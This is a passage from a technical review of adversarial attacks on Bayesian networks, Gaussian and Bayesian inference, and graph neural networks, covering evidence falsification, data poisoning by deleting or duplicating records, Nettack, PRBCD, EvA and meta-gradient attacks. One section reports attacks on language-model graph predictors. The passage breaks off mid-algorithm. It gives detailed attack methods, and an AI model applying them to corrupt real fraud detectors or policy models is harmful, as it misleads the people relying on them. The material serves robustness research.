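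The observer can also withstand chosen flips if they are spread out. For any number $c$, there is a height $k$ such that inference remains accurate when the attacker flips at most $c$ leaves in every subtree of height $k$. This again requires $d\varepsilon^2$ to exceed a constant times $\log d$. The algorithm first flips leaves at random itself, so that no single leaf has much influence, and then runs belief propagation. (The paper's overview describes these random flips as rare, but the proof flips each leaf with a probability just under one half.)

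It is unknown whether belief propagation, or any other method, can withstand the attacker who can corrupt only a random set of leaves all the way down to $d\varepsilon^2=1$. The theorems also leave some constants unspecified and assume a regular tree with an $\varepsilon$ known to the observer, so they don't give a safe percentage of corrupted observations for a real system. They do suggest that a defender should consider which observations an attacker can reach, as well as how many.

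### Plausible false evidence in Gaussian models

False evidence is less useful to an attacker if it looks suspicious. Caballero, LaRosa and colleagues (2024), in *Indiscriminate Disruption of Conditional Inference on Multivariate Gaussians*, study this trade-off when the variables follow a joint bell curve with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. A user observes $z$ and estimates the unobserved variables $Y$ by their conditional mean:

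$$\mu_{Y|z}=\mu_Y+\Sigma_{YZ}\,\Sigma_{ZZ}^{-1}\,(z-\mu_Z).$$

The matrix $\Sigma_{YZ}$ holds the covariances between unobserved and observed variables. If these are all zero, false evidence has no effect. The conditional covariance $\Sigma_{Y|Z}$ doesn't depend on $z$, so an attacker can shift the estimates but not the uncertainty the user attaches to them.

The attacker replaces the true evidence $z'$ with the permitted $z$ that maximises

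$$w_1\,m^{\top}\Sigma_{Y|Z}^{-1}\,m\;-\;w_2\,(z-\mu_Z)^{\top}\Sigma_{ZZ}^{-1}(z-\mu_Z),\qquad m=\mu_{Y|z}-\mu_{Y|z'}.$$

The first term measures disruption and equals $w_1$ times twice the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The second penalises improbable evidence, taking correlations into account. For example, suppose two observed variables have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Before weighting, raising both by 1 from their means gives a penalty of 1.05, but raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 gives a penalty of 20. An attacker who wants to avoid suspicion therefore has to falsify related observations consistently.

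In one experiment, a user estimated typical home values in four Arizona counties from those in the other eleven. The attacker changed each observed value by at most \$15,000, yet the estimate for Cochise County rose from \$45,000 to \$75,000 and Apache County's fell from \$109,000 to \$77,000. The KL divergence was 255, compared with 109 for random changes within the same limits.

The model itself probably contributed to these large errors. It treated monthly values from 2016 to 2023 as independent, which Caballero and colleagues concede is ill-advised, and the user applied it to January 2000. Home values in different counties tend to rise together, so the model may treat a small departure from the usual pattern as strong evidence.

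The attack did much less damage to a model that predicts a borrower's interest rate from seven facts, such as income and existing debt. Changing each fact by up to 10% lowered the predicted rate from 12.7% to 12.1%, with a KL divergence of only 0.007. Judging by these figures, the model's predictions have a standard deviation of about five percentage points, so the seven facts determine the rate only loosely. This limits what an attacker can achieve by falsifying them.

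An attacker who doesn't know the means and covariances can draw many plausible sets of values and choose the evidence that works best on average across them. In the home-value experiment, guesses centred on the true parameters worked about as well as full knowledge. But two of four alternative sets of guesses gave KL divergences of 58 and 38, lower than random changes produced. Secrecy may therefore protect such a model better than it protected Wang and Gong's fraud detector, although this test used only one set of true evidence.

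Evasion attacks are also possible against non-Gaussian models. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) develops gradient-based attacks that change either a particular prediction or the whole distribution of predicted outcomes.

### Adding cases to change the learned edges

In the examples above, the model was already fixed. An attacker who can alter the training data may also change which variables the model connects.

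The PC algorithm learns the edges of a Bayesian network by testing statistically whether each pair of variables is independent, including when other variables are held fixed, and joining the pairs that appear dependent. It then works out as many edge directions as it can, starting with cases where two unconnected variables both point to a third, and chooses the remaining directions at random without creating a cycle.

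Adding a few cases can change the result of an independence test when they contain a rare combination. Suppose that among 10,000 patients, 100 have visited a certain region, 600 have an illness, and 6 are in both groups, as expected if the two are independent. An attacker who adds six patients who are in both groups raises the chi-squared statistic to 5.2, above the usual threshold of 3.84 for declaring dependence. If each group contained half the patients, the attacker would need to add about 200 cases to cross that threshold.

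Researchers tested such attacks on the Chest Clinic network, a textbook model of lung disease. They simulated 10,000 cases and ran the PC algorithm at the 5% significance level:

| Change to the learned network | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| Add an edge between a visit to Asia and "tuberculosis or lung cancer" | 3 added |
| Add an edge between tuberculosis and lung cancer | 8 added |
| Add an edge between bronchitis and lung cancer | 13 added |
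| Add an edge between smoking and "tuberculosis or lung cancer" | 40 added |
| Add an edge between smoking and shortness of breath | 74 added |
| Remove the edge between a visit to Asia and tuberculosis | 3 modified |
| Remove the edge between smoking and lung cancer | 114 modified |

An attacker could remove the edge between smoking and lung cancer and then add one between smoking and shortness of breath, producing a model in which smoking directly affects breathing but not cancer. This took 188 cases, or 1.9% of the original number.

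The number of cases needed depends heavily on which cases are used. Linking smoking to shortness of breath took 74 cases of smokers with that symptom, but would have taken 1,701 cases of non-smokers without it.

These results come from one small network and simulated data. The PC algorithm also failed to recover the true network from the clean cases, so some of the edges it learned may have been fragile before the attack.

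*Detecting Adversarial Attacks in the Context of Bayesian Networks* proposes a defence with two layers. The first measures the distance between networks learned before and after new data arrive, and flags the data as potentially malicious if the network changes. An attacker could avoid this by adding cases slowly, so the second layer looks for observations that conflict with the original model. The paper reports that the method detects both sudden and slow attacks. However, a defender who rejects every change would also reject legitimate data that correct a mistake in the original network.

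### Deleting and replicating true records

An attacker can also mislead a Bayesian model by deleting some true records and duplicating others. Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, show how to use these changes to move the model's posterior (the probability distribution of its unknown parameters given the data) towards a distribution of the attacker's choice.

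Let $w_i$ be the number of copies of record $X_i$ that remain, so 0 means the attacker has deleted it and 2 means the attacker has duplicated it. With parameters $\theta$ and prior $\pi(\theta)$, the altered posterior is

$$\pi_w(\theta\mid X)\;\propto\;\pi(\theta)\prod_i \pi(X_i\mid\theta)^{w_i}.$$

The attacker chooses the weights that bring $\pi_w$ closest to the target $\pi_A$ in KL divergence, with at most $B$ deletions and extra copies in total. Another limit caps the copies of any one record. If $w_i$ could take fractional values, the gradient with respect to it would be

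$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_w}[\log\pi(X_i\mid\theta)]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_A}[\log\pi(X_i\mid\theta)].$$

If the gradient for a record is positive, the current posterior explains that record better than the target distribution does, so the attacker should delete it. If the gradient is negative, the attacker should duplicate the record. The gradient can be estimated using only samples from the current posterior and the target. One family of attacks allows fractional copies of records when solving the problem, then rounds to whole numbers, while another changes one record at a time.

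Carreau and colleagues tested the attack on a trial of microcredit among 16,560 businesses in Mexico. With the original data, the average estimated effect on profit was −4.71, and the 95% credible interval, the range that contains the effect with 95% probability, slightly crossed zero. After 20 deletions and duplications, or 0.12% of the data, the average rose to 6.28 and the interval ran from 0.02 to 12.43. Because this interval excludes zero, a policymaker would see apparent evidence that microcredit works.

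In a model of Boston house prices, 30 changes to a dataset of 404 records lowered the estimated effect of an extra room from 3.2 to 0.8 and left the effect of a house's age almost unchanged. The attack mainly removed records of expensive houses with many rooms and cheap houses with few.

Neither attack depends on a graph between objects, and both models treat the records as independent once the parameters are known. The attack works on any Bayesian model whose posterior the attacker can sample. Earlier work measured how few records an analyst must delete to reverse an ordinary statistical conclusion, so the weakness isn't specific to Bayesian methods.

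Removing duplicates is only a partial defence. It may discard genuine repeated records, and an attacker can still delete records, which is harder to detect.

### When deleted records affect a decision elsewhere

Dependence matters more when separate groups of records share parameters. In *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026) let the attacker target a few averages or a decision instead of specifying a complete posterior.

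One experiment used a survey of radon, a radioactive gas, in 919 homes across Minnesota's 85 counties. A regulator must decide whether to require work on a new home's basement in Lake County. The work costs 2,000, and the health cost is 700 for each unit of radon, up to a limit of 50,000. Let $g(\theta)$ be the expected health cost minus 2,000. The regulator requires the work if the posterior average of $g$ is positive, so a developer who wants to avoid it has to make that average negative.

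The effect of a small change in a record's weight is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w_i}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_w}[g(\theta)]=\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_w}\!\big(g(\theta),\,\log\pi(X_i\mid\theta)\big).$$

If the regulator modelled each county separately, with no shared parameters, this covariance would be zero for every home outside Lake County, and deleting those homes would not affect the decision. But the survey model uses partial pooling, which combines each county's data with a trend estimated from all counties. This makes estimates more reliable in counties with few measurements, but it also lets an attacker influence one county's estimate through data from the others.

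The attacker deleted only seven homes from the data, all in five counties other than Lake County. This reduced the expected health cost in Lake County from about 2,188 to 1,976, which reversed the decision. The deletions lowered both Lake County's predicted radon level and the estimated variation between homes. Less variation also reduces the expected cost, because unusually high readings contribute heavily to the average.

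Naveiro and colleagues chose Lake County because the original decision was fairly close, so the result doesn't show that seven deletions would reverse a typical decision. The attacker also knew the data, the model and the regulator's costs. Even so, checking only the target county's records would have missed this attack.

Another experiment used 152 soil samples from along the river Meuse, with a model that allows nearby sites to have similar levels of zinc. Deleting 20 samples lowered the estimated effect of frequent flooding from 0.42 to 0.05, and the credible interval, which had been entirely positive, became −0.21 to 0.30. A simpler attack, which deleted the 20 samples that individually gave the strongest support for the effect, was much less effective. The better attack took account of how the samples, the other variables and the spatial pattern interact. The experiment did not test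 a model without spatial dependence, so it is unclear how much that dependence helped the attacker.

Correlated variables can also make an attack easier to notice. In a simulated regression with two predictors correlated at 0.8, the attacker tried to move the first predictor's coefficient from about 2 to 0. Changing half of the 200 records achieved this but also moved the second coefficient from about −0.8 to 0.7. When the attacker tried to keep the rest of the posterior unchanged, the second coefficient stayed near −0.6, but the first fell only to about 0.5. With a correlation of 0.2, the two attacks moved the first coefficient by about the same amount.

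## Changing edges to mislead a trained graph neural network

A graph convolutional network (GCN) averages over a node's neighbours, so an attacker can change a trained GCN's predictions by changing edges. Nettack, introduced by Zügner and colleagues in 2018, was one of the first attacks to do this. Later attacks search more thoroughly and work on much larger graphs.

### How Nettack chooses its changes

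Let $\hat A$ be the matrix of the GCN's averaging weights, $1/\sqrt{\tilde d_i\tilde d_j}$, with 0 for pairs of nodes that share no edge. A two-layer GCN computes

$$\operatorname{softmax}\big(\hat A\,\sigma(\hat A X W_1)\,W_2\big),$$

where $X$ holds the attributes, $W_1$ and $W_2$ hold the learned weights, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The non-linear function $\sigma$ makes it hard to work out how a new edge will affect the result. Nettack therefore trains a surrogate model that leaves $\sigma$ out. The two weight matrices then merge into a single matrix $W$, and the model becomes

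$$\operatorname{softmax}(\hat A^2 X W).$$

This surrogate predicts a node's label from a weighted sum of label scores. Each row of $XW$ gives one node's scores for the possible labels, which don't depend on the edges. The entry of $\hat A^2$ for nodes $v$ and $u$ is the weight that $u$'s scores have in the prediction for $v$. It is zero unless $u$ is within two edges of $v$. By changing edges, the attacker changes which nodes' scores contribute to a prediction and how much weight each has.

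For a target $v$ with original label $c_0$, Nettack tries to maximise the gap between the best other label and the original one:

$$\mathcal L=\max_{c\ne c_0}\,[\hat A^2XW]_{v,c}-[\hat A^2XW]_{v,c_0}.$$

If an account scores 2.0 for "fraud" and 0.5 for "honest", the gap (honest minus fraud) is −1.5, and the surrogate changes the account's label to "honest" once the gap is positive. Softmax doesn't change which label scores highest, so Nettack can omit it.

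The attack then makes one change at a time:

1. For every permitted edge change, calculate the gap that would result.
2. Do the same for every permitted attribute change.
3. Make the change that gives the largest gap.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out.

Adding or deleting an edge affects only the degrees of its two endpoints and the paths that pass through them. Zügner and colleagues derive a formula that updates each entry of $\hat A^2$ in constant time, so the attack never has to recalculate the whole matrix. Attribute changes are even simpler, because with the edges fixed, adding attribute $i$ to node $u$ changes the gap between labels $c$ and $c_0$ by exactly $[\hat A^2]_{v,u}\,(W_{i,c}-W_{i,c_0})$.

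Nettack calculates the effect of each single change on the surrogate exactly, but its sequence of changes may not be the best one, because it never makes a change that becomes useful only after the next one.

### Direct attacks and attacks through neighbours

An attacker who cannot alter the target's edges can add edges to its neighbours instead, but the surrogate's formula shows why these have less effect. Suppose the attacker wants node C to influence the prediction for target T. If the attacker connects them directly and they have no neighbours in common, C's weight in T's prediction is

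$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_T\,\tilde d_C}}\left(\frac1{\tilde d_T}+\frac1{\tilde d_C}\right).$$

If the attacker connects C to T's neighbour A instead, the weight is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_T\,\tilde d_C}}\cdot\frac{1}{\tilde d_A}.$$

When all three nodes have the same number of edges, the direct edge gives C exactly twice as much weight as the indirect edge does. Only the direct edge also brings C's other neighbours within two edges of T.

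Zügner and colleagues measured the difference on three small graphs, the largest with 2,810 nodes. In each of five random splits they chose 40 targets that the surrogate had labelled correctly, and allowed two more changes than the target had edges. For attacks through neighbours, they let Nettack alter five randomly chosen neighbours of the target but not the target itself. The table gives the share of targets that a GCN still classified correctly:

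| Attack | Cora-ML papers | Citeseer papers | Political blogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| Random edges to nodes with other labels | 61% | 60% | 36% |
| Simple gradient attack | 3% | 7% | 41% |
| Nettack through five neighbours | 67% | 62% | 86% |
| Nettack on the target | 1% | 2% | 6% |

These figures showed in 2018 that GCNs were vulnerable, but they are a poor estimate of the risk to a deployed model today. The models had no defence, and the attacker was allowed a generous number of changes. The researchers retrained the GCN on each altered graph before measuring its accuracy, so the table shows the effect of poisoning. Direct attacks were extremely successful both in this setting and against GCNs with fixed weights.

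The direct attack remained effective when the attacker saw only the 10% of the Cora-ML graph closest to the target. To attack through neighbours, the attacker had to see about 75% of the graph and make more changes.

### Why nodes with few edges are easier to attack

A simplified model shows how a target's degree affects the number of changes an attacker needs. Suppose a node's score is the plain average of its own value and its neighbours' values, all of which are 1. The attacker adds neighbours with a value of −1 until the average turns negative. A node with two edges starts with a total of 3, so the attacker needs to add four neighbours. A node with 20 edges starts with a total of 21, so the attacker needs to add 22.

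In general, a node of degree $d$ needs $d+2$ additions, which equals Nettack's budget. Deleting a supportive edge lowers the total by the same amount as adding a hostile one, so mixing the two doesn't reduce the number of changes needed. With five changes, an attacker could flip the node with two edges, but the node with 20 would still average about 0.6.

Nettack's direct attacks failed more often on targets with more edges, even though the attack's budget grew with the target's degree. The share of targets that withstood a direct attack rose from 0.3% for those with one to five edges to 5% for those with more than 100. The GCN was also more accurate on well-connected targets before the attack.

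A real attacker can often succeed with fewer changes, because a GCN gives more weight to neighbours with fewer edges. If each of the 20 original neighbours has nine edges, and each new neighbour had only one before the attack, normalisation gives each new neighbour nearly twice the weight of an original one. In a single layer, 12 additions to the node with 20 edges are then enough, instead of 22. The attacker can also choose neighbours whose attributes point strongly to the wrong label. With plain averaging and new neighbours that have a value of −5, five additions are enough.

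### Searching with gradients

Nettack is designed for one target at a time. To lower accuracy across a graph, an attacker needs a set of changes that works well for many nodes together. Let $A$ be the matrix of existing edges, and let $P_{ij}$ equal 1 if the attacker changes the pair $i,j$. The problem is then

$$\max_{P}\ \mathcal L\big(f_\theta(A\oplus P,\,X)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad P_{ij}\in\{0,1\},\ \ \sum_{i<j} P_{ij}\le\Delta.$$

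Here $f_\theta$ is the trained model, $\Delta$ is the budget, and $\oplus$ means that a 1 in $P$ adds a missing edge or deletes an existing one.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) first lets each $P_{ij}$ take any value between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability of changing that pair. It then uses the gradient to find which probabilities to raise and takes a step in that direction.

If the probabilities now add up to more than the budget, the attack projects them back to the closest permitted values. It subtracts the same amount from each value and sets any negative results to zero. For example, with a budget of one change, values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 become about 0.63, 0.33 and 0.03.

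After many steps, the attack uses these probabilities to sample actual edge changes. The projection only keeps the expected number of changes within the budget, so the attack must reject samples that exceed it. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) describes drawing several samples and returning the one that does the most damage.

The gradient depends on the model's parameters, so this is a white-box attack.

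### Attacking large graphs in blocks

PGD stores a value for every pair of nodes, so doubling the number of nodes roughly quadruples the memory it needs. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) report in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* that an attack on PubMed, a citation graph with 19,717 nodes, takes around 20 GB. Just storing the full matrix of edges for a graph of 111 million papers would take 49 million GB.

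Projected randomised block coordinate descent (PRBCD) is an attack that works on a random sample of node pairs called a block. It takes a gradient step for those pairs only and projects the result onto the budget. It then keeps the pairs with the highest probabilities and replaces the rest with new random pairs. At least half the block changes each time. In the final stage, the attack stops replacing pairs and refines the ones it has. The additional memory it needs depends on the block size instead of the number of pairs in the graph.

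The method works without examining most pairs of nodes, because an attacker doesn't need the single most damaging edge if many others are nearly as damaging. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) used it on arXiv, a citation graph with about 169,000 nodes, with blocks of one million pairs and 200 rounds of replacement. The graph has about 14 billion pairs, so the attack could have examined at most 1.4% of them.

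On Cora-ML, Geisler and colleagues lowered a GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 64.5% by changing 10% of the edges. PGD, which considers every pair of nodes, lowered it to 66.2%, so considering the pairs in blocks did not weaken the attack there. On a graph of 2.4 million products, changing about 2% of the edges lowered accuracy to below 60%, roughly that of a neural network that uses no edges. But that graph has about 62 million edges, so the attack required more than 1.2 million changes. The result is evidence of how the model performs in the worst case, but it doesn't show what an ordinary fraudster could do.

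Attacks on single nodes need far fewer changes. The table gives the share of targets whose predictions changed when the attacker could alter a number of edges equal to a quarter, a half or all of the target's degree:

| Graph | Attack | Quarter of degree | Half of degree | Full degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | PRBCD | 38% | 65% | 96% |
| Cora-ML | SGA | 36% | 51% | 82% |
| Citeseer | PRBCD | 42% | 66% | 85% |
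| Citeseer | SGA | 34% | 50% | 72% |
| arXiv | PRBCD | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| arXiv | SGA | 58% | 90% | 98% |

SGA, an earlier attack, chooses its changes using a linear surrogate model and searches only part of the graph around the target. PRBCD attacked the GCN directly. Its advantage over SGA probably comes partly from this white-box access, but its wider choice of edges may also contribute, because PRBCD usually did better even when the victim was the same kind of linear model as SGA's surrogate.

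The dataset affected the success rate as much as the choice of attack did. With a budget of a quarter of the target's degree, PRBCD succeeded more than twice as often on arXiv as on Cora-ML. A robustness test on a small citation graph can therefore greatly underestimate vulnerability to attack on a large one.

### Why the choice of loss matters

Accuracy changes only when a node's predicted label changes, so it has no useful gradient. A gradient attack therefore has to maximise a smoother loss, usually cross-entropy, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. Cross-entropy is often good enough for a single target, but it can waste the attacker's budget when there are many targets.

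Suppose an attacker with two possible labels can do one of two things:

| Effect of the change | New errors | Rise in cross-entropy | Rise in tanh margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower $p$ from 0.10 to 0.01 at a node the model already gets wrong | 0 | 2.30 | 0.02 |
| Lower $p$ from 0.51 to 0.49 at a node the model gets right | 1 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Choosing edge changes to maximise cross-entropy strongly biases an attack towards changes that don't reduce the network's accuracy. Geisler and colleagues saw this on large graphs, where the loss often rose while accuracy stayed the same.

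They propose the tanh margin instead:

$$\tanh\Big(\max_{c\ne c^*}z_c-z_{c^*}\Big),$$

where $z_c$ is the model's score for label $c$ before softmax and $c^*$ is the correct label. The function is steepest where the two scores are equal and flattens out in both directions. It therefore concentrates the attack on nodes whose labels are close to flipping.

An alternative is to apply cross-entropy only to nodes that the model still classifies correctly. On PubMed, a greedy attack using this loss reduced accuracy by twice as much as one using ordinary cross-entropy. The loss hardly helped PGD, because a node dropped out of it as soon as it was misclassified. The next projection could then undo the changes that had flipped the node, so it would switch back and forth. The tanh margin avoids this because it still rewards pushing a flipped node slightly past the decision boundary.

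An attack that uses cross-entropy can therefore make a model look more robust than it is. This matters most when the budget is small compared with the number of nodes, as it usually would be in practice.

### Searching sets of edges directly

Even with a better loss, gradient attacks can misestimate the effect of changing an edge. The gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, but an attacker can only add or delete the edge completely. Zügner and colleagues had already found that the two effects often differed and sometimes had opposite signs. The gradient also treats each edge separately, although the effect of changing one edge can depend on another.

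Suppose an attacker wants a distant node B to influence the prediction for T but cannot connect them directly. The attacker could add the edges T–A and A–B, where A is a node whose attributes favour neither label. In a two-layer GCN, adding A–B alone has no effect on T because B is still out of reach, and adding T–A alone only gives T a neutral neighbour. Adding both brings B within two edges of T. But the gradient for A–B is exactly zero at the start of the search, so it gives no sign that the edge could be useful.

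*EvA*, published at the ICLR conference in 2026, avoids gradients altogether and uses a genetic algorithm. Each candidate attack is a list of node pairs to change, no longer than the budget. The search works as follows:

1. Create a population of random candidates, each made up of pairs that include at least one target.
2. Apply each candidate to the graph, run the model and measure its accuracy on the targets.
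3. Keep the candidates that lower accuracy the most.
4. Create new candidates by joining part of one good list to part of another.
5. Replace some pairs in the new lists at random, leaving out targets that the attack has already flipped, and return to step 2.

Because the algorithm measures accuracy directly, it doesn't need a surrogate loss. It also tests complete sets of edge changes, so it can find those that mislead the network only in combination.

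A much simpler genetic attack from 2018 had done worse than gradient methods, and the experiments in *EvA* show which changes made its genetic search more effective. On Cora-ML with a 10% budget, a basic genetic search left a GCN with 76.9% accuracy. Choosing the random replacements more carefully, as in step 5, lowered this to 68.8%. Changing only the objective, to accuracy, lowered it to 48.3%, and making both changes lowered it to 42.0%.

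On average, EvA reduced accuracy by about 11% more than the best previous attack. Giving PRBCD larger blocks or more steps made little difference, while EvA kept improving with a larger population. This supports the paper's claim that gradient attacks stop far from the best solution, although EvA's result may not be the best either.

The advantage varied with the dataset and the budget. On a graph of Amazon computer products, accuracy fell as follows:

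| Budget | After PRBCD | After EvA |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 77.3% | 72.9% |
| 2% | 73.6% | 70.1% |
| 5% | 66.9% | 65.7% |
| 10% | 62.0% | 60.1% |

EvA's results varied by about three points, more than the gap at the two larger budgets. Its gains on this graph were therefore clearest at the small budgets, which a real attacker is more likely to have.

On the arXiv dataset, much of EvA's improvement came from attacking the targets one group at a time, with a share of the budget for each group. At a 10% budget, this lowered accuracy under EvA's attack from 63.5% to 47.6%. The technique also made PRBCD considerably stronger, though still weaker than EvA.

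The percentages in *EvA* can't be compared directly with those of Geisler and colleagues, whose 10% budget means 10% of all edges in the graph. In *EvA*, it means 10% of the edges attached to the nodes under attack, which make up a tenth of the graph. The models were also trained on different parts of the graph. Only comparisons within the same paper show which attack is stronger.

For a single target, accuracy can only be 0 or 1, so it doesn't show whether the search is making progress, and EvA uses the tanh margin instead. PRBCD did better with one edge change, but EvA did better with two or more. On Cora-ML, with up to ten changes, PRBCD failed to flip 16 of the targets and EvA failed to flip two.

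EvA can also optimize attack objectives that have no gradient. One version was designed to reduce the number of predictions covered by a robustness certificate. On Cora-ML, an attack budget of 5% pushed the share of nodes that were both correctly classified and certified below the accuracy of a network that ignores edges. The model's ordinary accuracy stayed the same, so a defender who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the attack.

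The attacker can work without the model's parameters but must run the model on a very large number of altered graphs. A bank can easily do this to test its own fraud detector, but an outside fraudster could do it only if the bank let him submit thousands of versions of its payment network and see the results.

### Graph transformers

A graph transformer lets every node draw information from every other node, not only from its neighbours. Most of these models still use the edges to compute positional encodings, which are numbers that describe a node's place in the graph. An encoding may record how many edges a node has, or the length of the shortest path between two nodes.

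Standard gradient attacks don't work on many of these models because they use whole-number quantities, such as path lengths, which have no gradient. Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, replaced these quantities with continuous ones. For example, a node with 3.4 edges gets 60% of the encoding for three edges plus 40% of the encoding for four. An edge with a probability of 0.1 counts as a path of length 10, so an unlikely edge barely shortens any route. When every edge probability is 0 or 1, the modified model gives the same predictions as the original.

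They then ran white-box PRBCD attacks on five transformers and compared them with ordinary GNNs. No kind of model was consistently safer:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Assign nodes to clusters in synthetic graphs | At small budgets, transformers were more robust than ordinary GNNs |
| Classify Reddit threads | All models lost accuracy at a similar rate |
| Detect fake news from retweets | Some transformers were much less robust than a GCN |

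In the cluster task, each cluster has only one labelled node, and most of the attack's changes were at those nodes. Even random changes did some damage. The damage reflects both how little information the graph contains and a weakness in the models.

The fake-news results are more relevant to a real attacker. Each graph is a tree of users who retweeted a story, and the attacker attached users from other trees, as if they had retweeted it too. Changing up to 2% of the edges this way could halve a model's accuracy.

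One transformer, the Spectral Attention Network (SAN), withstood the fake-news attacks surprisingly well. On the Reddit threads, however, changes calculated for a GCN damaged SAN more than the attack designed for SAN did. The SAN attack can only approximate the matrix decomposition behind the model's encodings, so its gradients may be poor. Foth and colleagues report the strongest of nine attacks on each model, so the result doesn't depend only on that approximation, but SAN may still be less robust than it appears.

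### Models that use language-model features

When nodes have text, such as a paper's abstract or a user's profile, a language model can supply the attributes or make the prediction itself. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroGAR*, tested 13 such models on graphs they had not seen in training. Their edge attack changed between one and 30 edges per target, depending on the graph. The table gives the average fall in accuracy relative to each model's accuracy before the attack, with a separate attack on the text for comparison:

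| How the model predicts | Models | Edge attack | Text attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A GNN compares nodes with descriptions of the labels | 4 | 18.4% | 8.3% |
| A language model gets the node and its neighbours as text | 4 | 3.1% | 21.2% |
| A language model gets an encoded version of the graph | 5 | 2.5% | 20.3% |

The language models may have resisted the edge attack because they could rely on the target's own text, which the attack left unchanged. This reliance would also explain why they did worse when the attacker rewrote that text.

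Individual models varied widely around these averages. Among those that received the graph as text, Vicuna-7B lost 13.1% of its accuracy, while Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B became slightly more accurate under attack. Among those that received an encoded graph, two lost about 14% to 15%, and three gained about 5% to 6%. These gains and losses nearly cancel out, so the second group's average loss of 2.5% doesn't mean that edge attacks are harmless to this kind of model.

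The comparison also favours the language models because Zhang and colleagues used SGA to choose all the edge changes on a GCN surrogate, then applied them to every model. Those changes were more likely to transfer to other GNNs than to a language model. On the fake-news graphs, Foth and colleagues found that attacks designed for each transformer usually did much more damage than changes transferred from a GCN. An attack designed for the language models might likewise do more damage than Zhang and colleagues measured.

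Other work also finds that a model's dependence on edges affects how an attack changes its performance. *TrustGLM* (2025) ran Nettack and PRBCD against language models that use graphs. Attacks on one node at a time tended to harm models more if they depended heavily on edges, while a single PRBCD attack on the whole graph lowered overall accuracy more effectively. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) found that, in GNNs that take their attributes from a language model, altering text disturbed the structural information in the node representations much less than altering edges did.

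## Poisoning the graph a model learns from

In transductive learning, the altered graph is both the training data and the input the model classifies. False edges therefore change both the weights the model learns and the neighbours it averages over, which makes poisoning and evasion hard to separate.

Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, separated the two effects by swapping weights between graphs. They changed 25% of the edges in the Cora-ML citation graph, trained a model on each version and measured the accuracy of both sets of weights on both graphs:

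| Graph used for prediction | Weights learned from the original graph | Weights learned from the altered graph |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85% | 52% |
| Altered | 83% | Below 50% |

Nearly all the damage came from the model's learned weights, so deleting the false edges after training would hardly have helped. A defender who finds such edges also has to retrain the model.

Conversely, changes designed for a fixed model may lose their effect when the defender retrains. Peng and Xu (2026), in *Surrogate as Teacher*, used projected gradient descent with a cross-entropy loss to change 5% of the edges in Cora. A GCN trained on the altered graph was 83.7% accurate, slightly better than the 82.8% it achieved without an attack. Nettack's changes still worked after retraining, so an assessor has to test attacks with and without retraining.

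### The attacker chooses first

In a poisoning attack, the attacker picks a graph and the defender then trains on it. This gives a problem with two levels:

$$\max_{\hat G\in\Phi(G)}\ \mathcal L_{\text{atk}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(\hat G)\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\ \mathcal L_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(\hat G)\big).$$

Here $\Phi(G)$ is the set of graphs the attacker may produce from the original graph $G$. In Zügner and Günnemann's attack, this set contains the graphs that stay within the budget, pass Nettack's degree-distribution test and have at least one edge at every node. The loss $\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}$ measures how badly the trained model does on the unlabelled nodes. The attack that deletes and duplicates records to mislead a Bayesian model has the same two levels.

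Trying every graph is infeasible. Cora-ML has 2,810 nodes and therefore about 3.9 million pairs of nodes, so finding even the best single change this way would take 3.9 million training runs. Duality doesn't help either, because training a neural network isn't a linear program, as the inner problem in convex adversarial collective classification was.

### Differentiating through the training steps

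Zügner and Günnemann instead treat the graph as a training setting and calculate how a small change to the graph would affect the final loss. They call the result a meta-gradient.

A model with a single weight $\theta$, which starts at 0, shows why this differs from an ordinary gradient. The model gives a labelled account the score $a\theta$, where $a$ is 1 if a certain edge exists and 0 if it doesn't. It gives an unlabelled account, far from that edge, the score $\theta$. Both accounts should score 1. One training step of size 0.5 on half the squared error moves $\theta$ to $0.5a$, so the unlabelled account scores 0.5 when the edge exists. Deleting the edge doesn't change that score if $\theta$ is held fixed, but if the model is retrained without the edge, $\theta$ stays at 0 and the score falls to 0. The derivative of the unlabelled account's error, $\tfrac12(1-0.5a)^2$, with respect to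 $a$ is −0.25 at $a=1$, which correctly indicates that weakening the edge raises the error.

In general, after $T$ training steps,

$$\frac{d\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}}{dG}=\frac{\partial \mathcal L_{\text{atk}}}{\partial G}+\frac{\partial \mathcal L_{\text{atk}}}{\partial \theta_T}\,\frac{d\theta_T}{dG},\qquad \theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\alpha\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{train}}\big(f_{\theta_t}(G)\big).$$

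The term $\partial\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}/\partial G$ measures how changing the graph affects the attack loss when the model's weights are fixed, which is all an evasion attack needs. The other term measures the effect through training, and the attacker calculates it by differentiating back through every training step to the initial weights.

The attacker doesn't know the labels of the unlabelled nodes, so Zügner and Günnemann tried two substitutes. One maximises the loss on the labelled nodes, on the grounds that a model with a high training error will probably also do badly elsewhere. The other guesses the missing labels and maximises the loss against those guesses. With guessed labels, the attack works as follows:

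1. Train a surrogate model on the original graph and use it to label the unlabelled nodes.
2. Give the surrogate new random weights and train it for 100 steps on the current graph.
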